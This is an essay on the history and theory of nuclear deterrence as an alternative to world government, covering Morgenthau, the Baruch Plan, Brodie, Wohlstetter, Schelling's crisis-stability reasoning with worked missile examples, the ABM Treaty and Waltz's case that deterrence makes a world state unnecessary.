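# Nuclear deterrence as an alternative to world government, and whether the argument carries over to AI powers

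## Why nuclear weapons seemed to require a world state

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It took shape during the Cold War, and the nuclear powers still rely on it. Governments treat it as a military policy, but it is also one answer to the question in political theory of whether separate states can live safely with nuclear weapons or need a government over them all. Many people in 1945 thought they needed one. Deterrence theorists, including the American strategist Bernard Brodie and later the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, replied that fear of retaliation could keep the peace without a world government. In the 2020s, writers on artificial intelligence began to apply their argument to states competing to build very powerful AI.

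The call for world government had prominent supporters at first. The international relations scholar Campbell Craig recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) how Hiroshima and Nagasaki led Albert Einstein, the University of Chicago's president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson to demand a world state at once. They believed that only a world state could prevent a third world war fought with atomic bombs. As late as 1950 a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism.

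These people wanted to abolish anarchy, which in the study of international politics means the absence of any higher authority that can make laws for states and enforce them. The term does not imply disorder, since states in anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But a state has no police to call if its neighbour breaks a treaty.

A world state would police the nations under it. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt extended that definition to the whole world. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, adopts Wendt's version, in which a world state holds a monopoly of force that its subjects accept as legitimate, can make and enforce law over all of them, and acts as a single agent. For the nuclear problem, Craig insists only on the monopoly, because an authority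 whose members kept their own missiles could not compel them to obey, and the first serious quarrel would end in war or in the authority's collapse. A world state in this sense is a single authority with a monopoly of major weapons over the whole world, though it could leave much else to local governments.

Realists were the most surprising of the thinkers who came to believe that the bomb required a world state. *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?* (Grieve-Carlson, 2007), a review of Craig's book on the subject, reduces realism to three premises: the survival of the state comes before everything else, a balance of power is the best way to secure it, and private morality should not bind foreign policy. People who hold these views do not normally favor world government.

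### Three claims that cannot all be escaped

The problem they ran into consists of three claims.

1. As long as states with nuclear weapons live in anarchy, nuclear war will come sooner or later.
2. Only a world state can end anarchy.
3. Rival states will not create a world state.

Anyone who accepts all three must expect a nuclear war. This is the world-state dilemma, in which nuclear weapons make a world state necessary but rivalry among states makes one unattainable.

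States could not remain separate and simply get rid of the weapons, because effective general disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government", as Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the period, told another Senate subcommittee in 1957 in a phrase that Craig quotes. Someone would have to search every country for hidden bombs and be strong enough to take them from a government that refused to give them up. Even after the weapons were destroyed, people would still know how to build more.

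### The argument from Hobbes

The reasoning behind the first two claims is much older than nuclear weapons. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them would live badly, even if most of them were peaceable. Each person knows that the others can kill him and can't be sure that they won't, so he arms or strikes first. When the others see him arming, they have more reason to be afraid. Promises don't help when nobody enforces them. Hobbes called this condition a war of all against all, meaning a standing readiness to fight, with or without actual battles. His solution was for everyone to submit to a power strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

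Hobbes's argument for government becomes an argument for a world state if it is applied to states instead of persons. Hobbes did not draw that conclusion. He saw that kings were permanently armed against one another, but thought this bearable because their subjects could go on working behind the frontiers. Nuclear weapons removed that protection and left states about as exposed to sudden death as Hobbes's individuals were without a government. In a secret paper of January 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, noted that no defence then in view could guarantee the protection of vital points, and that a relatively small number of bombs could kill millions. They also thought that the bomb made aggression more tempting because it raised the value of surprise.

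Craig defines anarchy as a condition in which major war is possible, and infers that anarchy combined with nuclear arsenals points to an eventual nuclear war. Since a possible war need not happen, the inference depends on risk accumulating over time. If the chance of nuclear war is one percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Over five centuries it is below one percent. Any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes war nearly certain over a long enough period. The novelist Martin Amis had this in mind when he complained that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which he put at roughly the remaining life of the sun.

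Nuclear war is almost certain to happen eventually if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk keeps falling fast enough, the total over all future years can stay well short of certainty. So the claim that war must come depends on a prediction about how frightened governments will behave, not on logic alone.

### Morgenthau's impasse

Morgenthau accepted the need for a world state late and reluctantly, after hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles changed his mind. In 1947 he had warned that a world state might become a "totalitarian monster", and for a while in the 1950s he was drawn to the idea that the United States could fight limited nuclear wars.

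Grieve-Carlson gives the fullest account of this reasoning in the case of Reinhold Niebuhr, the theologian and fellow realist whose views changed in the same way. If a state's survival takes priority over everything else, a state that is losing a limited nuclear war will escalate rather than accept defeat, and the war will not stay limited. But an unlimited thermonuclear war destroys the state it was supposed to save. Realists had always regarded war as the last means of protecting the state, and now it could not serve that purpose. They could not dismiss this problem as idealism because it followed from their own first premise.

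By 1960 Morgenthau had accepted that nuclear weapons required a world state. The threat of nuclear war, he wrote, suggested "the abolition of international relations itself" by merging all national sovereignties into one state with a monopoly of the most destructive weapons. But he thought nobody could build it. As Craig reconstructs his position, neither superpower would disarm without being sure that the other was doing the same, only a world government could make them sure, and they could not agree on a world government while they were still competing for power. Morgenthau saw two ways around this problem. The United States could disarm alone and leave the Soviet Union unopposed, or the West could conquer the Soviet Union and impose a world state by force. He found both unacceptable, which left only negotiations to ease particular disputes. In the 1960s he turned most of his attention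 to opposing the Vietnam War.

### The attempt of 1946

When Morgenthau was writing, the United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals. Conditions for an agreement had been far better in 1946, when the Americans had a few primitive bombs, the Soviets had none, and the two countries had just won a war as allies. Even then they could not agree on an arrangement much weaker than a world state.

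In January of that year the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were doubtful from the start. They wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of sovereign nations, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They saw a world state as the ultimate solution but described it as "apparently unattainable". Military planners had therefore set out most of the dilemma in one paragraph fourteen years before Morgenthau's conversion.

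Their remark about ninety-nine percent is more reasonable than it sounds. A country would gain almost nothing by hiding one percent of its tanks, but if it hid a few atomic bombs while its rival scrapped all of its own, it would have a monopoly and could dictate terms.

The State Department asked a board of consultants for a plan to deal with this problem. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March. It considered making inspection the main safeguard but rejected the idea. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs share much of the same process, so inspectors would have to follow every step. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Worst of all, as in Hobbes's state of nature, a nation that feared its rival was cheating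 had a strong motive to cheat too.

So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Any such plant run by a nation would then be proof of a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

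The scheme was ingenious, but the Authority had no army, so it still relied on the same armed states as before. If a government seized the plants, other nations would have a warning and some time, but the response would be up to them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Washington in its closing section that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have facilities at home and would be in a favourable position.

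The Americans would eventually have had to give up their bombs, their stocks of fissionable material, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the associated secrets. But they would have done so in stages, and the report set no date for ending bomb production. The Soviet Union would have had to make concessions early, because the Authority's first job was to survey and control raw materials, which meant foreigners looking for uranium on Soviet territory. Stalin would also have had to abandon the crash programme he had launched in August 1945 to build a bomb.

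Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it tougher. In the speech of 14 June known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. Baruch said a country giving up winning weapons "must have more than words to reassure it", so the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

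Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. His plan would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, have each country punish violations under its own laws, and keep the veto (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Under each government's plan, the other would take the risk first.

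Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet facilities to bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained at the time that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

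Control of the agency was another problem, because only the United States had the experts to staff it and the forces to act against a violator. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected with reason that any such body would be "in reality, probably… American". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already suggested exploring whether other nations would appoint the United States trustee of the bomb, though they conceded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to agree. They also considered a common pool of weapons under the UN Security Council, but could not work out where to store it, because the Council had no territory and any country that held the bombs could seize them.

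The Americans never settled among themselves how to enforce a treaty. Department of State minutes from August 1946 record a member of Baruch's delegation saying that things would be easier with no bombs anywhere in the world, which left open how anyone would then deal with a violator. Baruch hoped the military could help answer that question. His quarrel over the veto did not address enforcement either. As critics told him, only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty, and countries can go to war without a Security Council vote.

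In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council because Moscow could veto it there. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on papers from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

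This is one messy case. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, including Stalin's personal hostility to inspection and both sides' fondness for propaganda. They can imagine success only in a very different history, perhaps one in which Stalin died in 1945. The talks also tested partial control, not a world state. Craig reads the episode as evidence that only a world state would have made it safe enough for either government to disarm, which may be right. But creating a world state would still require deciding in what order to collect the weapons and who would control them, the two issues on which the talks stalled. The record is good evidence that states which distrust each other as much as these two did will not create a common authority over their weapons, but weaker evidence that no rivals ever will.

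### Which claim to give up

Wendt thinks rivals will eventually unite in a world state, because peoples will find that they cannot secure recognition as equals without one. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, once argued for creating a world state sooner by waging war on the Soviet Union. That idea lost whatever appeal it had once the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which they first tested in August 1949. Daniel Deudney, a political theorist, denies that ending anarchy requires a state.

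Deterrence theorists dispute only the first of these claims. They do not expect a world state or see an urgent need for one, because they think nuclear weapons themselves can keep the yearly risk of war close to zero. A government gains nothing from a surprise attack if it knows it will be destroyed in return. In 1946 nobody could be sure of that retaliation. A first strike might well have destroyed the other side's bombs before they could be used, and the fear Hobbes described would then have pushed both governments towards striking first.

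## Mutual vulnerability and the conditions that make it stable

In November 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". He thought surprise and terror were part of its nature. If so, a government in a serious quarrel had a strong reason to attack first, and the supporters of a world state were right to hurry.

Bernard Brodie (1946) pointed out in *Implications for Military Policy* that the bomb favours an aggressor only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation, a condition Oppenheimer had assumed without stating. If the victim can still use its own bombs, the attacker destroys the victim's cities only hours or days before losing its own. The attacker could try to evacuate its cities, but if it did so early, its rival would notice and do the same. If it waited until the moment of attack, it might save some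 of its people but none of the factories and buildings they depended on. Brodie concluded that victory would not be worth the destruction, even if it were guaranteed in advance.

Retaliation did not have to be certain either. A good chance of it was enough, or even a belief that there was a good chance. "The prediction is more important than the fact," Brodie wrote. Deterrence can work even if retaliation is unlikely, when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. For example, a government that values the territory it hopes to seize at one unit and its own cities at fifty loses on average by attacking whenever the chance of retaliation is above two percent.

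Brodie's chapter appeared in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book by five Yale scholars. In an earlier chapter, he explained why neither good defences nor a larger arsenal would protect an attacker. On 28 August 1944, the best day for the British defences against German V-1 flying bombs, 101 approached England and only four reached London. Four atomic bombs would have been enough to ruin the city. If 2,000 bombs can destroy either country's economy, a country with 6,000 is hardly better off than a rival with 2,000.

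The American political scientist Glenn Snyder later named the two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, as a fortress or a strong army does. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, and a country can use it even when it cannot protect itself at all. Brodie relied mainly on punishment, but he also thought that an aggressor would have to invade and occupy its victim to finish the war, and that the difficulty of doing this across an ocean might deter it.

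Brodie credited the economist Jacob Viner with the idea that surprise might matter less than people supposed. Viner's lecture on the bomb, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, appeared in print in January 1946. According to an outline of it on Stanford University's website, Viner noted the general agreement that striking first was an advantage, but he expected countries to keep their bombs in more than one place. An attacker then could not count on destroying them all.

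Viner expected a small country with atomic bombs to become more than a pawn in power politics, because nobody could conquer it without suffering heavy damage. Brodie doubted that such a country would dare to threaten a great-power neighbour that could overrun it within days and take revenge during the occupation.

### What Brodie and Viner wrote about world government

Later writers have used the argument from retaliation as a reason to do without a world state. In 1946, Brodie complained of a "passionate and exclusive preoccupation" with world government among scientists and laymen who presented it as the only alternative to ruin and never asked whether anyone could bring it about. He objected to their ignoring feasibility and military policy, but he did not argue that a world government would be undesirable or that fear of retaliation made it unnecessary.

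In *The Absolute Weapon*, he wrote that turning mankind away from nationalism was worth wishing for and promoting, but he did not expect it to happen soon enough to help. Separate national governments would have to handle the bomb in the meantime. He asked whether the bomb made war unlikely enough to give society time to "adjust its politics to its physics".

He also wrote that he was not especially concerned with whether national or international power guaranteed retaliation. He thought it was too early to dismiss international control of bomb production, given the warm reception of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He did not think a purely military solution would be adequate.

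Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute behind the book, went further in his introduction, arguing that the threat of retaliation could support a disarmament treaty. He shared the Joint Chiefs' worry about hidden bombs, but thought that a country that cheated could win only "ashes" if other countries could retaliate. He still wanted inspectors, as well as diplomats to settle disputes before any country tested the threat.

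According to the Stanford outline, a second-hand source, Viner thought world government was unlikely in the near future because two states dominated the world and neither would give up its vital interests for it. He thought power would have to be spread more evenly first. In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (reprinted as Viner 2024), he looked instead to conciliatory diplomacy among the great powers and support for the United Nations.

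Viner therefore accepted one part of the world-state dilemma, that rivals would not unite, at least for the time being. Brodie challenged another part, that nuclear weapons must make war more likely as long as states remain separate. But his challenge applied only if governments had taken care to make retaliation possible. Otherwise, he wrote, the bomb would clearly encourage aggression.

### A force that can strike second

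By the late 1950s many people in the West assumed that fear on both sides had made a major war almost impossible. Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He had studied American bomber bases at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The bases were few and their locations were well known. The Soviet Union could win without destroying American cities if it destroyed the bombers on the ground, because the United States would then have little left to retaliate with.

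Brodie had considered an attack that removed all chance of retaliation, but he thought the preparations would be too large to hide. That was reasonable when the attacker would need thousands of atomic bombs and the aircraft to carry them. Hydrogen bombs and ballistic missiles made it less reasonable, because one weapon could now destroy an air base within half an hour of launch.

Wohlstetter listed the requirements a retaliatory force must meet. It must be affordable and safe enough to run every day in peacetime. It must survive the enemy's attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must have enough range to reach enemy territory, and they must penetrate its defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and other protection.

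Losses at these hurdles compound. A country with 500 bombers might have only a fifth of them left after an attack. If four in five of the survivors receive their orders, nine in ten of those reach enemy territory and half of those get past the defences, only 36 arrive over their targets, and the enemy will base its plans on that number.

A second-strike force is the part of an arsenal that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used to retaliate. When each of two rivals has a second-strike force large enough to destroy the other, they are in a condition of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Governments may be in this condition whether or not they like it or plan for it.

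Brodie had anticipated some of the remedies. In 1946 he proposed spreading the retaliatory force over many remote reservations, storing its weapons underground and giving it a communications system of its own. He also saw the value of a base at sea "which cannot be plotted on a map". The United States began sending submarines with nuclear missiles on patrol in 1960, and put many of its land-based missiles in silos, which are underground launch shafts of reinforced concrete.

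Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter's paper, drew a different lesson from it. The commentary accepted that deterrence depends on the force left after an attack, and inferred that America's deterrent must be "overwhelming — not marginal". A very large force would leave more weapons intact after an attack. But if its weapons could also destroy the rival's, the rival would have good reason to fear a first strike, and that fear would endanger both sides.

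### Why one side's fear endangers both

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether two perfectly rational governments could reason themselves into a war in the same way.

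Suppose a country would suffer damage F if it struck first and greater damage S if its rival did, and it puts the probability of an attack by the rival at p. Striking first brings damage F for certain, while waiting brings damage pS on average. A government that only wants to limit the damage will therefore strike when p is greater than F/S.

Two countries can end up at war even if neither wants one and both reason correctly. Suppose that each sees a 12 percent chance that the other will attack by mistake or in a panic. One has well-protected forces and would strike first only if it put the chance of an attack above 40 percent. The other keeps its bombers in the open and has a threshold of 10 percent, so it attacks. If the protected country understands its rival's position, it will expect that attack and try to strike sooner, although the original 12 percent risk would not have led it to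 strike.

This is why strategists speak of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It depends on F and S being close together. If the rival could do about as much damage after a first strike as before it, even a very frightened government has no reason to launch one.

It also follows that a country can become safer when its enemy's missiles become harder to destroy. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, concluded that a government could work with its enemies to prevent surprise attack as part of its own military policy. This was a new reason for arms control, because Schelling asked which weapons made it tempting to shoot first, while earlier advocates of disarmament had mostly wanted fewer weapons.

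### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

Protected forces make a surprise attack unattractive, but they may not deter an aggressor from taking something small. Hitler made several gains without fighting because other governments were horrified by the thought of another great war, and in 1946 Brodie worried that fear of the bomb might help a future blackmailer in the same way. If the Soviet Union had seized West Berlin, an American president who responded by destroying Moscow would have lost New York. Soviet leaders knew this, so they might not have believed a threat to destroy Moscow.

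In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed that a government in this position can make a "threat that leaves something to chance". It begins or continues a confrontation that might escalate to nuclear war by accident, for example through a misread signal or a local commander who fires when he should not. American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a battle with them might have grown into a nuclear war that neither government intended. A Soviet leader who put that chance at one in fifty might well decide not to attack the city.

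Once a country has lost its cities, destroying the enemy's will not bring them back, so its leaders might not retaliate. But they might act from anger, or an officer might follow standing orders, and an attacker would be gambling its existence on their restraint. Brodie's remark that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter therefore applies here too.

The threat works only because the danger is real. Governments that compete by taking such risks must sometimes come close to a war they don't want, and their survival then depends partly on luck.

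### A worked example

A simple example shows how different weapons affect crisis stability. Suppose two rivals each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

If one side fires all 100 of its missiles, with one warhead for each of the other side's silos, it destroys about 80 missiles. The attacker then has none left, and the victim still has about 20 to retaliate with.

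If both sides move half their missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 50 remaining silos. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so two of the 50 survive. With the 50 missiles at sea, the victim has 52 left. Doubling the warheads on each silo helps the attacker very little, because it cannot target the half of the missiles that are at sea.

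Suppose instead that all the missiles stay in silos but each carries three warheads that can hit separate targets. These are multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which the United States first deployed in 1970. The attacker needs 200 warheads to put two on each of the 100 silos, which takes 67 missiles. Only four of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker still has 33. If both sides again put half their missiles to sea, the attacker needs 34 missiles to cover the silos and keeps 66, but the victim has 52 left.

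| Forces on each side | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead each, all in silos | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| One warhead each, half at sea | 100 | 52 | 0 |
| Three warheads each, all in silos | 67 | 4 | 33 |
| Three warheads each, half at sea | 34 | 52 | 66 |

If each missile carries one warhead, a country that attacks its rival's missiles disarms itself. If each carries three, one missile can destroy more than one of the rival's, which gives the advantage to whoever strikes first. Counting only the warheads left for use against cities, when all the three-warhead missiles are in silos, a country that strikes first faces retaliation from four missiles with 12 warheads, but if it waits and the rival strikes, it faces 33 missiles with 99. If damage is proportional to warheads, the ratio of the damage from striking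 first to the damage from being struck first (F/S) is 12/99, so the country should strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 12 percent.

With half of those missiles at sea, the comparison is between 156 warheads and 198, and the threshold rises to 79 percent. It would be higher still if a hundred warheads could destroy everything of value, since the other 98 would make no difference. So the submarines largely cancel the advantage that MIRVs give the attacker, provided that the rival cannot find the submarines. Improvements in sensors and accuracy could eventually put that in doubt.

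Schelling used a similar calculation to show that cutting the number of missiles could make war more likely. He supposed that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. If two rivals each cut their forces from 800 missiles to 200, a successful first strike would therefore become far easier.

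These figures are averages, and they treat each warhead's success as independent of the others. In the third case there is still only about a 2 percent chance that no silo survives, and the missiles in the four silos that survive on average could destroy a dozen cities. No sane government would attack at those odds in peacetime, but it might in a crisis if it was convinced that war was coming anyway. A real planner would be less confident than these figures imply, because nobody has ever fired 200 warheads at once and a guidance fault could affect them all.

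### Why the ABM Treaty limited defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to build a missile defence covering its whole territory.

The first case in the worked example shows the main reason. Suppose the attacker has interceptors that can shoot down 20 missiles. If it waits and the rival launches all 100 at its cities, 80 get through and the interceptors barely help. If it strikes first, the rival has only 20 missiles left to retaliate with, and the interceptors can stop them all. Interceptors are therefore far more valuable to a country that strikes first. A rival that sees them being built cannot tell whether their owner plans to do so, and has to allow for the possibility.

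The rival can respond by building more missiles or by putting more warheads on each. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm the defences it expected the Soviet Union to build. As the third case shows, MIRVs also make a first strike against silos more attractive. An attempt to protect cities could therefore make a crisis more dangerous for the people in them.

The treaty allowed each country to defend two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to a single site. Unlike interceptors around cities in general, those around silos help missiles survive to retaliate. Defending the capital gives the leadership a better chance of surviving to order retaliation, and 100 interceptors could not have protected the city against a determined attack by a superpower.

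An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Both countries went on adding MIRVs to their missiles through the 1970s, which increased one threat to crisis stability after they had restrained the other.

### The conditions

Mutual vulnerability gives both sides a reason to keep the peace if the following conditions hold.

1. Both sides have survivable forces. Enough weapons must survive a first strike, receive their orders and get through. It is not enough for one side to be secure, because the exposed side may strike out of fear.

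2. An attack is visible. Each government must be able to recognise an attack and to distinguish it from a false alarm. Brodie wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to act only after establishing "with certainty" that atomic bombs were hitting the country. A government whose missiles cannot survive does not have that much time, and may feel obliged to launch them on the strength of a radar warning.

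3. The victim knows who attacked. Brodie thought the contrary suggestion "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", since there were only two or three powers of the first rank and a serious quarrel would come before any attack. His answer is weaker in a world with nine nuclear-armed states, several of which can fire missiles from submarines.

4. Retaliation would do unacceptable damage. Nobody knows exactly how much that is. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, raised the question of whether a threat to kill, say, ten million Russians would be enough. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and had emerged as a superpower.

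5. Leaders are minimally rational. They need not be wise or humane, but they must want their country to survive and must see that an attack would destroy it. Brodie did not expect every ruler to meet even this standard. He hoped that a madman's generals would.

6. Governments have reliable control of their weapons. The weapons must fire when a legitimate leader orders it and at no other time, and it is hard to secure both. Brodie's plan gave the commander enough independence to retaliate if Washington had been destroyed. An officer with that much independence could also start a war by mistake.

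7. Both sides understand all this, and each knows that the other does. A secret submarine fleet deters nobody. Nor can a government reassure its rival by leaving its own cities undefended if the rival sees no connection between defences and a first strike. In 1967, when Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defence, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence was not. His government signed the ABM Treaty five years later, though the cost of the interceptors and doubts about whether they would work may have persuaded it as much as the theory did.

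## Waltz's argument that deterrence makes world government unnecessary

Kenneth Waltz did more than anyone to turn deterrence into a reply to the supporters of a world state, but he began much closer to their position than to Brodie's. In the spring of 1951, as a graduate student at Columbia University studying for an oral examination, he noticed that the writers on his reading list contradicted one another about why wars happen. He sorted them by whether they blamed human nature, the internal make-up of particular states, or the system in which all states live. His examiner was William Fox, one of the five contributors to *The Absolute Weapon*. Waltz developed the idea into *Man, the State and War* (1959), and told this story in a preface he added to the book in 2001.

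Waltz sided with those who blamed the international system for war. Monarchies, democracies and communist states have all gone to war, so no single form of government can explain why wars recur. Human nature can't explain it either, because it is the same in peacetime. Anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, has been constant. On this view, wars happen because nothing exists to prevent them, and they will continue as long as that is true.

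He made no exception for nuclear weapons. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, quotes a passage in which Waltz mocked the people who had expected dynamite or the balloon to end war, and guessed that somebody had once said the same of the spear. He wrote that "these prophets have all been false". A reviewer, David Singer, complained that the book "seems to leave us with the feeling that World War III is inevitable". Waltz called world government a logically sound remedy for war but unachievable in practice. In 1959 he accepted all three claims in the world-state dilemma and, like Morgenthau, had no way out of it, though he sounded less upset about it.

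### Two great powers or several

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) turned this idea into a general theory, neorealism or structural realism, which explains international politics by anarchy and the distribution of power among states. He compared states with firms. A market pushes firms to hold down costs whatever their managers are like, and those that don't tend to go bankrupt. Anarchy similarly pushes states to look after their own security, since nobody else will. He also criticized world government more harshly in this book. He thought the prospect of one would lead states to prepare for a world civil war, because the more power such a government had, the more reason they would have to fight for control of it.

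Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why some periods are more warlike than others. Waltz explained the difference by the number of great powers, and he argued that two are safer than several. He gave his reasons in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). In 1914 Germany's security depended on Austria-Hungary's survival, and Russia's on France's, so the most reckless member of each alliance could drag in the rest. In 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States could oppose them because its security did not depend on theirs. Each superpower relied mainly on itself. By Waltz's figures, the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 percent of its alliance's military spending in 1978, and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's.

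Two great powers also know whom to watch. Waltz conceded that they tend to overreact to each other, but he thought this led only to unnecessary weapons and some limited wars. When there are several great powers, each may hope that another will deal with a threat, and he considered this kind of miscalculation much more dangerous than overreaction.

Mearsheimer (2009), however, points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Europe had several great powers throughout the century after 1815, yet they fought only four wars among themselves, none nearly as deadly as the world wars. Waltz also came to rely less on the number of powers. According to Craig, in 1979 he still ranked the existence of only two great powers above nuclear weapons as a cause of the Cold War peace. By 1988 Waltz found it hard to believe that this was enough, given how deeply the superpowers distrusted each other. The Soviet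 Union broke up three years later, so having only two great powers cannot explain any peace since then.

### The argument in five steps

Waltz's mature argument is scattered across three decades of writing, but it comes down to this:

1. States want to survive.
2. Even a small nuclear force threatens an attacker's survival if some of it can survive an attack.
3. Any leader can see that threat.
4. Leaders will therefore stop short of a war that puts a nuclear state's vital interests at risk.
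5. Anarchy among nuclear states therefore no longer leads to great-power war.

Waltz's theory assumes a wish to survive, but he also offered evidence that even rulers who might seem to be exceptions have it. In his best-known paper on the subject, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz discussed Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom Western writers often cited as rulers who could not be trusted with nuclear weapons. Amin stopped provoking Britain when it seemed that British troops might intervene. Gaddafi kept border fighting with Egypt in 1977 from escalating and accepted mediation. Both wanted to stay in power, which they could do only if their countries survived.

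Hitler is a harder case. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would have deterred him in the 1930s, when he calculated carefully and expected Britain and France to stay out of his war with Poland. But he admitted that in 1945, with enemy armies closing in, Hitler would probably have been willing to fire whatever nuclear weapons he had. Waltz gave two reasons for not worrying too much about this. First, a defeated ruler loses his authority, and when Hitler apparently ordered the use of gas early in 1945, nobody obeyed. Second, no country would demand the unconditional surrender of a state with nuclear weapons or press it to the point of despair. The second reason is also his answer to Niebuhr's argument that the losing side in a limited war will escalate, because if both sides foresee the escalation, neither will try to win by much.

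Wohlstetter had shown how easily a large nuclear force could fail, but Waltz argued that even a small one is enough because an attacker could not be sure of destroying all of it. The attacker would have to know how many warheads the state has, where they all are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. There were about forty missiles on the island, so four might have been left. A poor country could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and its neighbours would not know which were real.

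Waltz thought that comparisons between arsenals meant little. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fight one another. Missiles aimed at cities only have to survive an attack by other missiles, not defeat them. McNamara had wanted to be able to destroy up to a quarter of the Soviet population and up to two-thirds of its industry, and Waltz called such requirements absurdly high. A major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would have hit a quarter of the country's industrial capacity. He therefore thought that China's few and inaccurate missiles could deter the Soviet Union. When an analyst objected that Soviet intelligence had almost certainly located "virtually every" one of them, Waltz replied that this was not good enough.

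Waltz was too quick to assume that states will protect their deterrent forces from attack. He wrote that "Deterrent forces are seldom delicate because no state wants delicate forces," but the US Air Force didn't want its bombers to be easy targets in the 1950s, and they were. A government can neglect the problem for years, or lack the money to solve it. In the meantime, it relies on the attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed, and a confident attacker with good intelligence may feel little uncertainty.

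The most distinctive step in Waltz's argument is that leaders can see the danger. Before 1945 they often went to war because they misjudged how it would turn out. Even intelligent leaders could make this mistake, because the result depended on allies, morale, generalship and untested weapons. In 1914 both France and Germany hoped to win. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States in the hope that a series of possible but unlikely events would all happen. Leaders don't need such estimates to judge a nuclear war, because it makes little difference whether the attacker loses two cities or ten. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz contrasted these two kinds of reasoning and called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He wrote that the catastrophe was "obvious to everyone", from heads of government to the man in the street, and he imagined leaders in a crisis asking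 only how to get out of the mess.

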